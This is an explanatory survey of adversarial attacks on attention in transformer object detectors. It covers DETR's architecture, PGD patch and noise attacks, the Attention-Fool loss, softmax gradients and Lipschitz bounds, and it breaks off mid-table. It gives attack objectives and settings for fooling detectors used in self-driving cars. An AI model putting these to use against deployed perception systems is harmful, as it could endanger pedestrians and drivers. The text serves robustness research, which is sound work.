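# Adversarial attacks on attention in transformer object detectors

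## How transformer detectors use attention, and where an attack can aim

An object detector finds the objects in an image and gives each one a bounding box (a rectangle around the object) and a class label such as "person" or "bus". Self-driving cars and mobile robots rely on detectors to notice vehicles, pedestrians and obstacles. For most of a decade the leading detectors were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which process an image with small filters that each cover only a small area at a time. In 2020 researchers at Facebook AI introduced DETR, short for "detection transformer", which adds attention layers that let every part of the image draw information from every other part. According to *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), DETR's descendants now achieve the best results on the major detection benchmarks.

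An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an input that makes a neural network fail, such as a garish sticker or noise too faint for a person to see. In most attacks on detectors, the attacker searches for pixel changes that make the output boxes and labels wrong. A smaller group of attacks targets the attention inside the detector. Their success doesn't automatically show that attention itself is the weak point, though papers that report them tend to conclude this. A transformer detector can fail for reasons that have little to do with its transformer. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) found in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* that DETR fails under standard adversarial noise much as CNN detectors do, and DETR also contains a CNN.

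### One image through DETR

Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, built DETR from a CNN backbone, an encoder, a decoder and a small prediction network. The backbone, typically a standard ResNet-50, shrinks the image by a factor of 32 in each direction, so a photograph of 640 by 960 pixels becomes a grid of 20 by 30 positions with 2,048 numbers at each. Another layer reduces these to 256 numbers per position, and the model arranges the grid as a sequence of 600 vectors, called tokens. Attention alone does not account for the order of tokens, so the model also adds a code for each token's position.

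The tokens then pass through six encoder layers. Each layer begins with self-attention, which compares every token with all 600 tokens (itself included) and computes a weighted mixture of their contents. Eight "heads" do this in parallel, each with its own learned projections and its own 600 by 600 table of weights. The layer adds the result to the token's previous vector, normalises the sum, and passes each token through a small feed-forward network. The addition limits what an attacker gains from attention alone, because a token's own content still reaches the next layer even when the weights become useless.

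The decoder starts from 100 object queries, which are learned vectors shared across all images. In each of its six layers, the object queries first attend to one another, which helps the model avoid reporting the same object twice. They then attend to the encoder's 600 output tokens through cross-attention, which is how image content reaches them. After the last layer, the prediction network turns each of the 100 vectors into one box and one class, which can be "no object". Images in COCO, the standard detection dataset, contain about seven objects on average, so most of the 100 predictions should be "no object".

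Training pairs each true object with exactly one prediction and penalises errors in the predicted class and box. Carion and colleagues apply this loss after every decoder layer, so each intermediate layer also produces usable predictions, which an attacker can target.

Carion and colleagues plotted the attention maps of a trained model and found that the encoder seemed to separate individual objects already, while the decoder attended mostly to extremities such as heads and legs. They also trained a version with no encoder layers, which scored 36.7 instead of 40.6 overall and lost 6.0 points on large objects. A detector can therefore learn to work fairly well without encoder attention. This is only weak evidence of how a trained six-layer model would perform if its attention is suddenly disrupted, because its decoder has learned to use tokens that six layers have already processed.

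### The attention formula, with one row worked out

Three learned matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value. The query of token $i$ meets the key of token $j$ in a dot product, and the model divides by the square root of the head's dimension $d$ (32 in DETR, since eight heads share 256 numbers):

$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_{s} e^{z_{is}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

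The scores $z_{ij}$ are the attention logits. The softmax (the middle formula) turns them into attention weights $a_{ij}$ that are positive and sum to one for each query. The output $o_i$ is the weighted sum of the values. In cross-attention, the queries come from the object queries, and the keys and values come from the encoder's output.

Suppose a query attends to four tokens with logits (3, 1, 0, −1). The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72, 1 and 0.37, which add up to 24.17. Dividing each by the total gives weights of about 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02, so the query's output comes mostly from the first token.

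If an attacker raises the last logit from −1 to 5 and leaves the others unchanged, its exponential becomes 148.4 and the total becomes 172.2. The fourth token now gets 0.86 of the weight, and the first token's weight drops to 0.12 although nothing about that token has changed. If this happens in most rows, the fourth token becomes a sink token, which most queries read from, and the attacker controls what it contains.

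The softmax weights depend only on the differences between logits in a row. Adding the same number to every logit in the row leaves the weights unchanged, so (4, 2, 1, 0) gives exactly the same weights as (3, 1, 0, −1). An attack can therefore change the logits without changing the weights.

### Deformable attention

Comparing every token with every other is expensive. Doubling the resolution of the grid in both directions gives four times as many tokens and sixteen times as many pairs. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Deformable DETR*, replaced the full comparison with a sparse one. Each query $q$ has a feature vector $z_q$ and a reference point $p_q$ in the image, and it reads the feature map $x$ at only a few places around that point:

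$$\text{DeformAttn}(z_q, p_q, x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} W_m \sum_{k=1}^{K} A_{mqk}\, W'_m\, x(p_q + \Delta p_{mqk})$$

Here $m$ indexes the heads and $k$ indexes the sampled points. $\Delta p_{mqk}$ is an offset from the reference point, $A_{mqk}$ is the weight of that sample, and $W_m$ and $W'_m$ are learned matrices. A sampled point usually falls between grid positions, so the model interpolates from the neighbours. By default, Zhu and colleagues use eight heads, each sampling four points on each of four feature maps of different resolution. Each head therefore samples 16 points per query, regardless of image size, and their weights sum to one.

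Deformable attention computes both the offsets and the weights from a linear projection of $z_q$, without using keys. In DETR, an attacker can make a token attract attention by changing its key to resemble the queries. Deformable attention has no query-key product to attack, and the content at a sampled point does not affect the weight it receives within that layer. The attacker has to change the features of the *querying* token instead, which alters where it samples or how it weights the samples. Changes elsewhere in the image can still do this, since the backbone and earlier layers mix information between positions, but a single conspicuous token can no longer draw attention from every query at once.

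Zhu and colleagues replaced only the attention that reads image features, in the encoder and in the decoder's cross-attention. The object queries still attend to one another by ordinary dot products, so the decoder does compute query-key products, but between vectors that have no fixed position in the image.

*DINO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) combined deformable attention with better training and better starting points for the object queries. (A self-supervised training method has the same name but is unrelated.) DINO uses 900 object queries, compared with 100 in DETR and 300 in Deformable DETR. It also picks the most promising encoder tokens and starts the queries from boxes at those positions. Damage to the encoder's output can therefore affect the decoder through both the features that cross-attention reads and the positions where the queries start.

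Where a detector uses attention also depends on its backbone. Zhang and colleagues tested DINO with ResNet-50 and with Swin-L, a large vision transformer. The Swin-L version has attention layers in the backbone as well as in the encoder that follows it.

### Measuring the damage

The usual score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP), which many detection papers shorten to AP. A prediction counts as correct if it has the right class and its box overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For each class, the evaluator ranks all predictions by confidence. At each point down the list, it computes the precision (the share of predictions so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of true objects found so far). Average precision summarises the resulting precision-recall curve in one number, and mAP is the mean over the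 classes.

COCO's main version of average precision also averages over ten overlap thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The COCO validation set has 5,000 images and 80 classes. DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone scores 42.0 out of 100 on clean images, which is the baseline for measuring how much an attack lowers its score.

A low mAP under attack means the attack is strong, but mAP alone doesn't show which kinds of error the attack caused. Missed objects, wrong labels, loose boxes and many confident false detections all lower it.

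### What the attacker may change and know

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels the attacker can set freely. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) define the task as finding the patch $p$ that maximises a loss when it overwrites a location fixed beforehand. They don't require the patch to be hard to see.

In a bounded perturbation, by contrast, the attacker may change the whole image, but no pixel value may move by more than a budget epsilon ($\epsilon$). A common budget is 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so this budget lets a red value of 100 end up anywhere between 92 and 108.

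For both kinds of change the standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes how an objective $J$ responds to each pixel, moves every pixel one small step in the helpful direction, and clips whatever has left the allowed range:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left[\delta_t + \alpha \,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_\delta J(x+\delta_t)\right)\right]$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image $x$, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the clipping function. To lower an objective instead of raising it, the attacker changes the plus sign to a minus. For a patch, the allowed range is every valid pixel value. Jayasundara and colleagues start from random noise within a budget of 8/255 and take ten steps of 2/255. They took this set-up from Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*. Ten steps of two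 levels can move a pixel across its full 16-level range.

The sign function discards the size of the gradient, so a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as a pixel with a large one. But if two influences pull the same pixel in opposite directions, the pixel moves in the direction of the larger one, and the smaller has no effect on that step.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim model's parameters and computes gradients through it. An attention-level attack needs gradients through the intermediate layers, because its objective is defined on them. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the change on one model, the source, and applies it to another without using the second model's gradients. Yahn and colleagues use the terms "victim-based" and "surrogate-based" for roughly this distinction. Nazeri and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average precision points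 the second model loses by the points the source loses. If the source falls by 40 points and the other model by 10, the transfer rate is 0.25.

A white-box result shows that a damaging change exists and that someone with full access to the model can find it. Transfer results give more evidence about what models share. An attacker needs a model with attention layers to compute an attention-level attack, but can then apply the resulting image to any detector, including CNNs. If these images harmed CNN detectors just as much, it would be hard to argue that they exploit something specific to transformers.

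### Where the objective sits

The attacks differ most in the quantity they optimise with PGD or a similar method. An output-level attack uses the predicted classes and boxes. AFOG, by Yahn and colleagues, is an output-level attack whose loss is the sum of a class term and a box term. Where true labels are missing, it treats the detector's predictions on the clean image as correct and pushes the predictions on the attacked image away from them.

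Each decoder layer in DETR predicts classes and boxes, and Nazeri and colleagues' attack uses the losses from the intermediate layers as well as the final one. It measures box errors by both coordinate distance and overlap. The attack sets no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, but includes it as a term in the weighted sum that the attacker minimises. This is still an output-level attack because its objective concerns classes and boxes.

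Attention-level attacks optimize an attention objective, either alone or together with one based on the predictions. Lovisotto and colleagues' Attention-Fool raises the attention logits between the queries and a key under the patch. Jayasundara and colleagues use invisible noise to push the encoder's attention logits towards a scrambled or flattened target. According to Lovisotto and colleagues, *Patch-Fool*, an attack on image classifiers, instead increases the post-softmax attention weights that other tokens give to the attacked patch. Logits and weights carry nearly the same information, but they can behave very differently as targets because the gradient from a weight must pass through the softmax to reach the image.

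An attack can also target deformable attention. In *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*, Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023) attack the sampling offsets, which they call pointers, and the scores that determine the sampling weights. Two of their four attacks target only these, so the attacker needs neither the true labels nor the detector's training loss.

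The choice of objective is independent of the choice between patch and faint noise:

| Attack | Objective | Change to the image | Models attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahn and colleagues | Predicted classes and boxes | Bounded perturbation | Transformer and CNN detectors |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Classes and boxes, with intermediate decoder losses | Noise with a penalty on its size | DETR |
| Lovisotto and colleagues | Attention logits | Patch | Image classifiers, DETR |
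| Jayasundara and colleagues | Attention logits; in DINO, the distribution over sampled points | Bounded perturbation | DETR, DINO |
| *Patch-Fool* (2022) | Attention weights | Patch | Image classifiers |
| Alam and colleagues | Sampling offsets and scores, in some variants also the detector's loss | Patch | Deformable DETR and a multi-camera detector |

Only one of these works combines an attention-level objective with a bounded perturbation, so a like-for-like comparison with output-level noise has to rely on that work alone.

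The sorting also describes what the attacker optimises, which can differ from what fails in the detector. The gradient of an output-level loss passes back through the whole detector, including the attention layers, so the resulting attack may also disrupt the attention maps. An attention-level attack lowers mAP only if its effect on attention changes the predicted boxes and labels. It also has to act through the backbone, because the attacker controls the pixels and can't change the logits directly. If an attention map and a detection both collapse, that alone doesn't show which caused the other.

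### Two other things called "attention"

Some attack papers use "attention" to mean a saliency heatmap, a map of the image regions that influenced a network's decision. Researchers can compute such heatmaps even for a CNN with no attention layers. Nazeri and colleagues mention a physical attack built on "multi-scale attention maps", which are probably heatmaps of this kind. Its developers transferred the attack to Deformable DETR without directly exploiting the transformer. A method can also use the victim model's real attention only to decide where to put a patch. *Patch-Fool* does this when it selects a region that receives high attention in the clean image. Lovisotto and colleagues treat that step as separate from the objective used to fill the patch.

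AFOG uses "attention" in another sense, to mean a learned map with one number per pixel, which strengthens or weakens the noise there. The map is part of the attacker's optimiser. It starts as all ones, and the gradient of the class and box losses updates it along with the noise. The attack does not need an attention layer in the victim, so Yahn and colleagues can also run it on CNN detectors.

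## Theory: why attention can be moved and why ordinary gradients miss it

Lovisotto and colleagues claim that, in dot-product attention, changing one token can capture the attention of nearly every query, and that an attacker who follows the gradient of an ordinary output-level loss will tend to miss that change. They support the first claim mostly with a synthetic model that uses random tokens, and the second with calculus and some measurements on trained models.

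### Two routes through an attention head

A small change to the image alters both the attention weights and the values, so the product rule splits the change in a head's output $o_i$ into two sums:

$$do_i = \sum_j (da_{ij})\, v_j + \sum_j a_{ij}\, (dv_j)$$

The first sum is the weight route, in which the query attends to different tokens. The second is the value route, in which the query attends to the same tokens but their contents have changed.

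Lovisotto and colleagues measured the size of the weight term relative to the value term in several trained models. On one natural image, the median ratio over tokens and heads was about 0.05 or less in most layers of the image classifiers ViT and DeiT. In DETR, it was 0.188 in the first encoder layer, 0.034 in the third and 0.112 in the sixth. Measurements on 100 COCO images with a higher-resolution version of DETR gave similar values (0.208, 0.039 and 0.147).

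With ratios this small, the gradient is almost the same as it would be if the attention weights were constant. When the two routes favor opposite changes to a pixel, PGD therefore usually follows the value route. The attack then uses its perturbation budget to corrupt the content of the tokens and does little to change which tokens the queries attend to.

But the ratio is weaker evidence than it looks. It is a median, so up to half of the entries could be much larger, and a few large entries can dominate a gradient. Its definition may also understate the weight route. The paper's formula describes the effect of raising every feature of every token by the same small amount. Taken literally, this adds the same vector to every key, and therefore the same number to every logit in a row, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. Only the change in the query can then move the weights, so the formula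 misses the changes to individual keys that let a sink token capture attention.

Output-level attacks can also disrupt attention. Jayasundara and colleagues point out that Yahn and colleagues saw the encoder's self-attention collapse under an attack that optimised only classes and boxes. The small ratio therefore describes a bias in the gradient and doesn't rule out such disruption.

Lovisotto and colleagues report that ViT models have larger ratios than DeiT models, especially in late layers (0.442 against 0.212 in the last layer of the smallest models), and that patches generally fool ViT models more easily. This fits their idea that a weak gradient through attention makes attacks less effective, but the two model families were also trained differently, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

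### What the softmax does to the gradient

The softmax is the usual explanation for the weak weight route. The derivative of an attention weight with respect to its own logit is

$$\frac{\partial a_{ij}}{\partial z_{ij}} = a_{ij}(1 - a_{ij})$$

The derivative is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5. At 0.999 it is about 0.001, because the weight of a key that already holds nearly all the attention can barely increase, and slightly lowering the key's logit barely reduces it. The curve is symmetric around 0.5, so the derivative is also about 0.001 at a weight of 0.001.

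Putting the softmax's full set of derivatives into the weight term gives a compact form:

$$\sum_j (da_{ij})\, v_j = \sum_j a_{ij}\,(v_j - o_i)\, dz_{ij}$$

If one key holds almost all the weight, the output $o_i$ is nearly equal to that key's value, so that key's bracket is close to zero. Every other key's bracket is multiplied by a tiny $a_{ij}$, so the whole sum is close to zero. The gradient through the values remains, because the dominant key's content still passes directly into the output.

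When a query gives a key almost no attention, the tiny attention weight scales down the gradient that reaches the key's token through both its value and its attention score. A patch that starts out with almost no attention therefore gets little guidance from an output-level loss through that layer.

A row can also have small derivatives without any dominant key. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) proves that the largest singular value of the softmax's Jacobian, the matrix of its derivatives, never exceeds 1/2. This value is the most the softmax can stretch a small change in the logits. It shrinks to zero as a row becomes one-hot, and it is only $1/N$ when the row spreads its weight evenly over $N$ tokens. For a grid of 600 tokens that is about 0.0017, about as small as for a row with 0.999 on a single key. The small ratios in DETR might therefore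 come from thinly spread attention rather than saturation, and the published medians aren't enough to tell which. The effect is weaker in deformable attention, where a uniform row over the 16 sampled points gives 1/16.

An objective on the logits avoids this factor. If the attacker maximises the average logit between one key and all queries, each logit counts equally, whether its current attention weight is 0.001 or 0.5. The gradient with respect to the key is the mean query divided by $\sqrt{d}$, so every step pushes the key in the direction that the queries have in common. In DETR's first encoder layer, only the convolutional backbone and linear projections lie between the pixels and these logits, so the gradient passes through no softmax. In deeper layers, some of the gradient has to pass through the attention softmax of earlier layers.

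Small gradients hurt PGD only when they compete with larger ones. *Patch-Fool*'s objective sums post-softmax weights over queries, so queries that already give the key about half their attention contribute much larger gradients than those that give it almost none. Lovisotto et al. and Jayasundara et al. both chose logits for this reason and report that logits worked better in their experiments.

The small derivative is accurate for small changes to a logit, but it doesn't predict the effect of large ones. If a key has a weight of 0.001, raising its logit by 1 increases the weight to only 0.0027, while raising it by 8 increases the weight to 0.75. Whether attention is a practical weak point therefore depends on whether an attacker can move a logit by several units.

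### A synthetic attack on one token

To see how large a change this takes, Lovisotto and colleagues simulated a single attention head with random tokens. Each token $x_j$ has $d$ features, drawn from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. The query projection multiplies a token by $-w$ and the key projection multiplies it by $w$. The attacker may change only token 0, by at most $\epsilon$ in each feature. The attack succeeds if at least 95% of the queries give token 0's key an attention weight of 0.99 or more.

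For positive $\mu$ the attacker subtracts $\epsilon$ from every feature of token 0. The logit between query $i$ and the attacked key becomes

$$z_{i0}' = \frac{(-w x_i)\cdot w(x_0 - \epsilon \mathbf{1})}{\sqrt{d}} = z_{i0} + \frac{w^2 \epsilon\, (x_i \cdot \mathbf{1})}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, so $x_i \cdot \mathbf{1}$ is the sum of the query token's features. That sum is about $\mu d$, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ leaves

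$$\text{rise in the logit} \approx w^2\, \epsilon\, \mu \sqrt{d}$$

With $w = \mu = \epsilon = 1$ and $d = 64$, the attacked key's logit rises by 8. If 100 keys started with equal logits, each had 1% of the attention weight. After the attack, the attacked key's exponential is $e^8 \approx 2{,}981$ times that of each of the other 99, so its share rises to $2{,}981 / (2{,}981 + 99)$, or about 97%.

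In the simulation, the rise varies between queries with a standard deviation of $w^2\epsilon$, so it is between 6 and 10 for most queries in this example. The clean logits also vary, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 for a given query. Because the exponential gives more weight to the high ones, the other 99 keys together weigh about 2.7 times as much as they would if the logits were equal. An attacked key that started at the average logit would end up with about 92% of the attention. Lovisotto and colleagues require 0.99, which takes a rise of about 9.2 even with equal logits, so $\epsilon$ has to be somewhat larger than 1.

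An $\epsilon$ of 1 is a large change here, equal to one standard deviation in every feature, and is just enough to cancel the token's mean. In the clean model, queries and keys point in opposite directions, and typical logits are near −8. The attack moves the token's key close to zero, where its logit is about 0. That key then receives the most attention without resembling the queries, because every other key still points away from them.

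Lovisotto and colleagues found in simulations that the required $\epsilon$ falls as $w$, $d$ or $\mu$ grows, as the formula predicts. The attention weight is very sensitive to these quantities because of the exponential. With DETR's 32 numbers per head and 600 tokens, and everything else set to 1, the logit rises by 5.7 and the key gets only 32% of the weight. Increasing $w$ from 1 to 1.5 raises that to 99.8%. We therefore can't use the toy model to judge how vulnerable DETR is without a good idea of the scales in the trained network.

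### Why one key can attract all the queries

Lovisotto and colleagues argue that when queries and keys form separate clusters, a key can move towards some queries without moving away from others. From a distant key, all the queries lie in roughly the same direction, so one movement brings the key closer to every query. In the synthetic model, the queries centre on $-w\mu$ in each feature and the keys on $w\mu$, and each cluster has a spread of $w$. The centres are therefore $2w|\mu|$ apart, which is $2|\mu|$ relative to the spread, whatever the value of $w$. The silhouette score, which compares how close points are to their own cluster and to the other one, rises with $|\mu|$ in their simulations.

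If $\mu$ is zero, the two clouds coincide. Subtracting $\epsilon$ then raises the logit for about half of the queries and lowers it for the rest, so the average logit does not increase.

However, the attack doesn't require queries and keys to form separate clusters. If both projections multiplied by $+w$, queries and keys would form a single cluster, and *adding* $\epsilon$ to every feature of token 0 would still raise its logit by about $w^2\epsilon\mu\sqrt{d}$. Because the logit is a dot product, which measures alignment, the attacker needs a direction that most queries share. Separate clusters in a trained model suggest that such a direction exists, but a model without them may still be vulnerable.

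A shared direction is likely in trained transformers because their normalisation layers usually add a learned offset, which moves the average token away from zero, and many implementations add separate learned biases to the queries and keys. Lovisotto and colleagues also plot the queries and keys of one DETR example, in which the patch moves the targeted key towards a visible cluster of queries. This single example doesn't show how common such clusters are across heads and images.

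### From the toy model to trained weights

In a trained head the logit is $x_i W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top / \sqrt{d}$, and the matrix product $W_Q W_K^\top$ takes the place of $w^2$. Its largest singular value is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Lovisotto and colleagues compared this value in trained models and in models with random weights. For DETR's encoder it increased between about 6 and 39 times:

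| Encoder layer | Weight-to-value ratio, 100 images | Largest singular value, random weights | Largest singular value, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.208 | 1.27 | 7.93 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 1.29 | 10.61 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 1.25 | 15.35 |
| 4 | 0.066 | 1.27 | 45.26 |
| 5 | 0.098 | 1.28 | 49.82 |
| 6 | 0.147 | 1.26 | 29.30 |

These numbers are not equivalent to $w^2$ in the formula, because the synthetic model stretches every direction by $w^2$, while a value of 49.82 may apply to a single direction among many. The attacker benefits from it only if the queries have a large shared component along the matching direction and the backbone allows the attacker to move the token that way by changing the available pixels. The synthetic attacker edits the token's features directly, whereas a real one has to work through a ResNet.

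Singular values also don't predict which models are easiest to attack. DeiT-B has larger values than ViT-B in all six layers that Lovisotto and colleagues list (175 against 61 in the first), yet their patches fool ViT-B more often. In trained DETR, the first encoder layer has the smallest value, yet their attack targets that layer. They chose it because they suspect that large activations from the CNN backbone make it brittle. If they are right, the size of the tokens matters more than the projections, and part of the weakness comes from how DETR joins a CNN to a transformer.

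### How fast attention can change in the worst case

Other theoretical work studies how much attention can amplify a change to its input in the worst case. A function is Lipschitz if, for some constant $K$, its output never changes by more than $K$ times the change in its input. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that dot-product self-attention has no such constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

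Their proof is easiest to follow when tokens are single numbers and each logit is the product of two tokens. If the querying token is 0, all its logits are 0, so it attends equally to every token and its output is their plain average. Moving it slightly away from 0 changes the output at a rate that depends on the variance of the tokens. For example, with the tokens 0, 10 and −10, the output for the first token is 0. Changing that token to 0.01 moves its output to about 0.67, an amplification of nearly 70. With 100 and −100 in place of 10 and −10, the rate of change at 0 is a hundred times higher. The tokens can be arbitrarily large, so this rate has no upper limit.

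In this example the sensitive token is the one whose own query changes. At exactly zero, its attention weights don't depend on the other tokens, so no small change to another token's key could attract its attention. The theorem therefore doesn't describe a sink token that attracts the other tokens' queries, and it doesn't directly support patch attacks of that kind. Jayasundara and colleagues cite it as motivation for their own attack but concede that it bounds a worst-case rate "rather than any specific perturbation".

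The theorem also depends on unbounded inputs, but pixel values have a fixed range. Kim and colleagues note that dot-product attention has a Lipschitz constant when its inputs are bounded, and they propose a modified attention that has one for all inputs. A CNN's Lipschitz constant is bounded for all inputs by the product of its layers' norms, though this bound can be far too large to be useful. Both kinds of network therefore have finite constants on real images, so the theorem alone can't show that a trained transformer detector is more fragile than a CNN.

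Later papers worked out bounds for limited inputs. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, these grow with both the number of tokens and their size. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, showed that for $n$ tokens of length at most $R$ the constant is no larger than

$$\sqrt{3}\,\|V\|\left(\|A\|^2 R^4 (4n+1) + n\right)^{1/2}$$

where $V$ is the value matrix and $A$ is the product of the key and query matrices, divided by the square root of the head's dimension. For a fixed $R$ the bound grows like $\sqrt{n}$. Castin and colleagues note that normalisation layers keep $R$ in check. DETR's first encoder layer receives its tokens from the backbone before any such layer in the encoder, so there only the network's weights and the range of the pixels limit $R$.

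Castin and colleagues then measured sensitivity in the language models BERT and GPT-2. In most of their tests on ordinary text, it grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$, slower than the worst-case rate of $\sqrt{n}$. The exception was pretrained GPT-2, whose sensitivity could grow even faster than $\sqrt{n}$, apparently because the size of its tokens varied with the length of the text. They also built artificial inputs in which one token differs from $n-1$ identical ones, and on these sensitivity grew like $\sqrt{n}$. If typical sensitivity in detectors also grew like $n^{1/4}$, quadrupling the number of tokens by doubling the grid's resolution would double the worst-case sensitivity but raise the typical one by only about 40%. They tested no detectors, though, and a model's response to ordinary inputs is weak evidence of what an attacker could find.

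Their analysis of very large tokens does connect to sink tokens. As tokens grow, each row of attention weights becomes one-hot, and the weight route disappears from the Jacobian. The value route remains, and it comes close to its $\sqrt{n}$ limit when one token holds the attention of a constant fraction of the queries. If 600 queries all read only from one token, any change to that token's value appears in 600 outputs at once, and the total change, measured as one long vector, is $\sqrt{600} \approx 24.5$ times as large. The bound by Yudin and colleagues has the same structure, with $P$ for the matrix of attention weights, $X$ for the tokens and $J_{\text{sm}}(P_i)$ for the softmax Jacobian of row $i$:

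$$\|J\| \le \|W_V\|\left(\|P\| + 2\|X\|^2\|A\| \max_i \|J_{\text{sm}}(P_i)\|\right)$$

A perfect sink sets the second term to zero and raises $\|P\|$ to its maximum of $\sqrt{N}$. Once the attacker has captured the attention, small changes elsewhere hardly move it, and the sink token's content spreads to every position. Yudin and colleagues found their bound tighter than earlier ones on ViT-L, an image classifier, with 196 tokens per image. But the bound covers only small changes around one input to one attention layer, while capturing attention takes a large change in the logits.

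A certificate is a number that the output provably can't exceed for any input change within a given budget. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, located the main difficulty of computing one in the product of queries and keys, not in the softmax. With a fixed query, the exact worst case is efficient to compute. If the query can vary too and each token's features range over intervals, the problem is NP-hard even with only two tokens. In the first encoder layer, a patch in one corner is closer to the fixed-query case, because queries far from it change relatively little. Noise across the whole image changes both queries and keys.

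*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks designed for certification, reports that nobody has certified a transformer against perturbations as large as those certified for convolutional models. This gap may reflect loose bounds rather than fragile models, and Ataei warns that existing methods can't distinguish the two. His own certificates for individual attention heads of GPT-2 were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those from standard methods, so at least some of the apparent fragility comes from the methods.

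## Patches that draw attention to a single token

Lovisotto and colleagues applied their theory in Attention-Fool, an attack that uses a small patch to create a sink token. They tested it in 2022 on image classifiers and on the original DETR models. Those results are now dated, since newer detectors mostly use deformable attention. Later patch attacks target that mechanism, as in Alam and colleagues' work, or the decoder, as in *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* (2026). The DETR experiment is still useful because Lovisotto and colleagues also repaired the attacked token and measured how much of the detector's performance recovered.

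### The Attention-Fool loss

The attacker targets the token under the patch. In a given head $h$ of layer $l$, every query has a logit with the target's key $k_*$. The attacker averages these logits over all $n$ queries and tries to raise the average:

$$L^{hl} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\bar q_j \cdot \bar k_*}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \bar q_j = \frac{q_j}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_s \|q_s\|}, \qquad \bar k_* = \frac{k_*}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_s \|k_s\|}$$

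The bars indicate that the queries in each head are divided by their average length, and the keys by theirs. This rescaling affects only the attacker's loss, and the model still computes attention from its ordinary logits.

A transformer has many heads, and the attacker doesn't know in advance which are easiest to capture. Attention-Fool therefore combines all of them with a smooth maximum:

$$L = \log \sum_{l} \sum_{h} e^{L^{hl}}$$

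Heads with a higher loss get a larger share of the gradient. If three heads had losses of 2, 1 and 0, their shares would be 67%, 24% and 9%. The attack therefore focuses more on the heads where it is already working, but still targets the others.

Without rescaling, the loss can favour a head just because its vectors are longer. Suppose one head has queries and keys of length 10, another has queries and keys of length 2, and both have 64 numbers per vector. Their logits can reach 12.5 and 0.5, so the smooth maximum could favour the first head by a factor of $e^{12}$, or about 160,000. Lovisotto and colleagues tried the loss without rescaling on the classifier ViT-B, which labels 85.0% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy was 13.5% under an ordinary patch attack, but 81.7% when they added the unscaled attention loss. The added loss presumably weakened the attack because the attention term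 outweighed the classification term and mainly increased logits in heads where large logits do little harm.

With the rescaling, a query and a key of average length have a logit between −1/8 and 1/8, so no head can outweigh another by more than about 1.3 to 1 unless the target's key grows much longer than average. The smooth maximum is then close to a plain average, which may explain why the plain average worked about as well. On ViT-B-384, a version of ViT-B for larger images, accuracy under attack was 2.5% with the smooth maximum and 3.5% with the average. A hard maximum, which uses only the single best head in the whole model, left accuracy at 59.7%.

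ViT and DeiT classify an image from a special class token, so an attacker targeting these classifiers can also use a more specific loss that raises only the logit between that token's query and the patch's key. In either version, the attacker adds the attention loss to the usual cross-entropy loss on the predicted class.

DETR has no class token, so Lovisotto and colleagues went back to averaging over all queries. They also attacked only the first encoder layer and took a hard maximum over its heads:

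$$L^{(1)} = \max_h L^{h1}$$

Both changes follow from their guess about large activations from the backbone. Their DETR tables don't compare the first layer with later ones, or the hard maximum with other ways of combining heads. The classifier results give little guidance, since attacking the first layer alone lowered ViT-B's accuracy to 0.0%, while attacking the second alone left it at 39.1%. Jayasundara and colleagues later found DETR's last encoder layer to be a better target than its first, but they used faint noise instead of a patch.

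### Logits against weights on image classifiers

*Patch-Fool*, from the same year, defines its objective on the attention weights instead of the logits. The attacker uses attention in the fifth layer to choose the patch's location, then updates the patch with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts its step sizes.

The attack also needs a correction to stop its two objectives from interfering with each other. When the gradient of the attention loss points partly against that of the classification loss, the attacker removes the opposing part. In a test on DeiT-B with a single patch, the classification loss alone left accuracy at 22.12%. Adding the attention loss without the correction made the attack much weaker, with accuracy at 63.46%. With the correction, accuracy fell to 18.95%, about three points lower than with the classification loss alone. With four patches, accuracy was 0.04% with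 or without the attention loss.

Lovisotto and colleagues compared the losses on 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a 16×16-pixel patch in the top left corner that covers exactly one token. To isolate the effect of the loss, they dropped *Patch-Fool*'s choice of location and replaced its optimiser with 250 steps of PGD with momentum, which follows a running average of past gradients. The table gives robust accuracy, the percentage of images that a model still classifies correctly under attack.

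| Loss | Momentum | ViT-B | ViT-B-384 | DeiT-T | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 85.0 | 86.4 | 69.4 | 82.0 |
| Cross-entropy | No | 13.5 | 31.2 | 19.8 | 36.0 |
| Cross-entropy and class-token loss | No | 2.6 | 13.0 | 11.7 | 33.7 |
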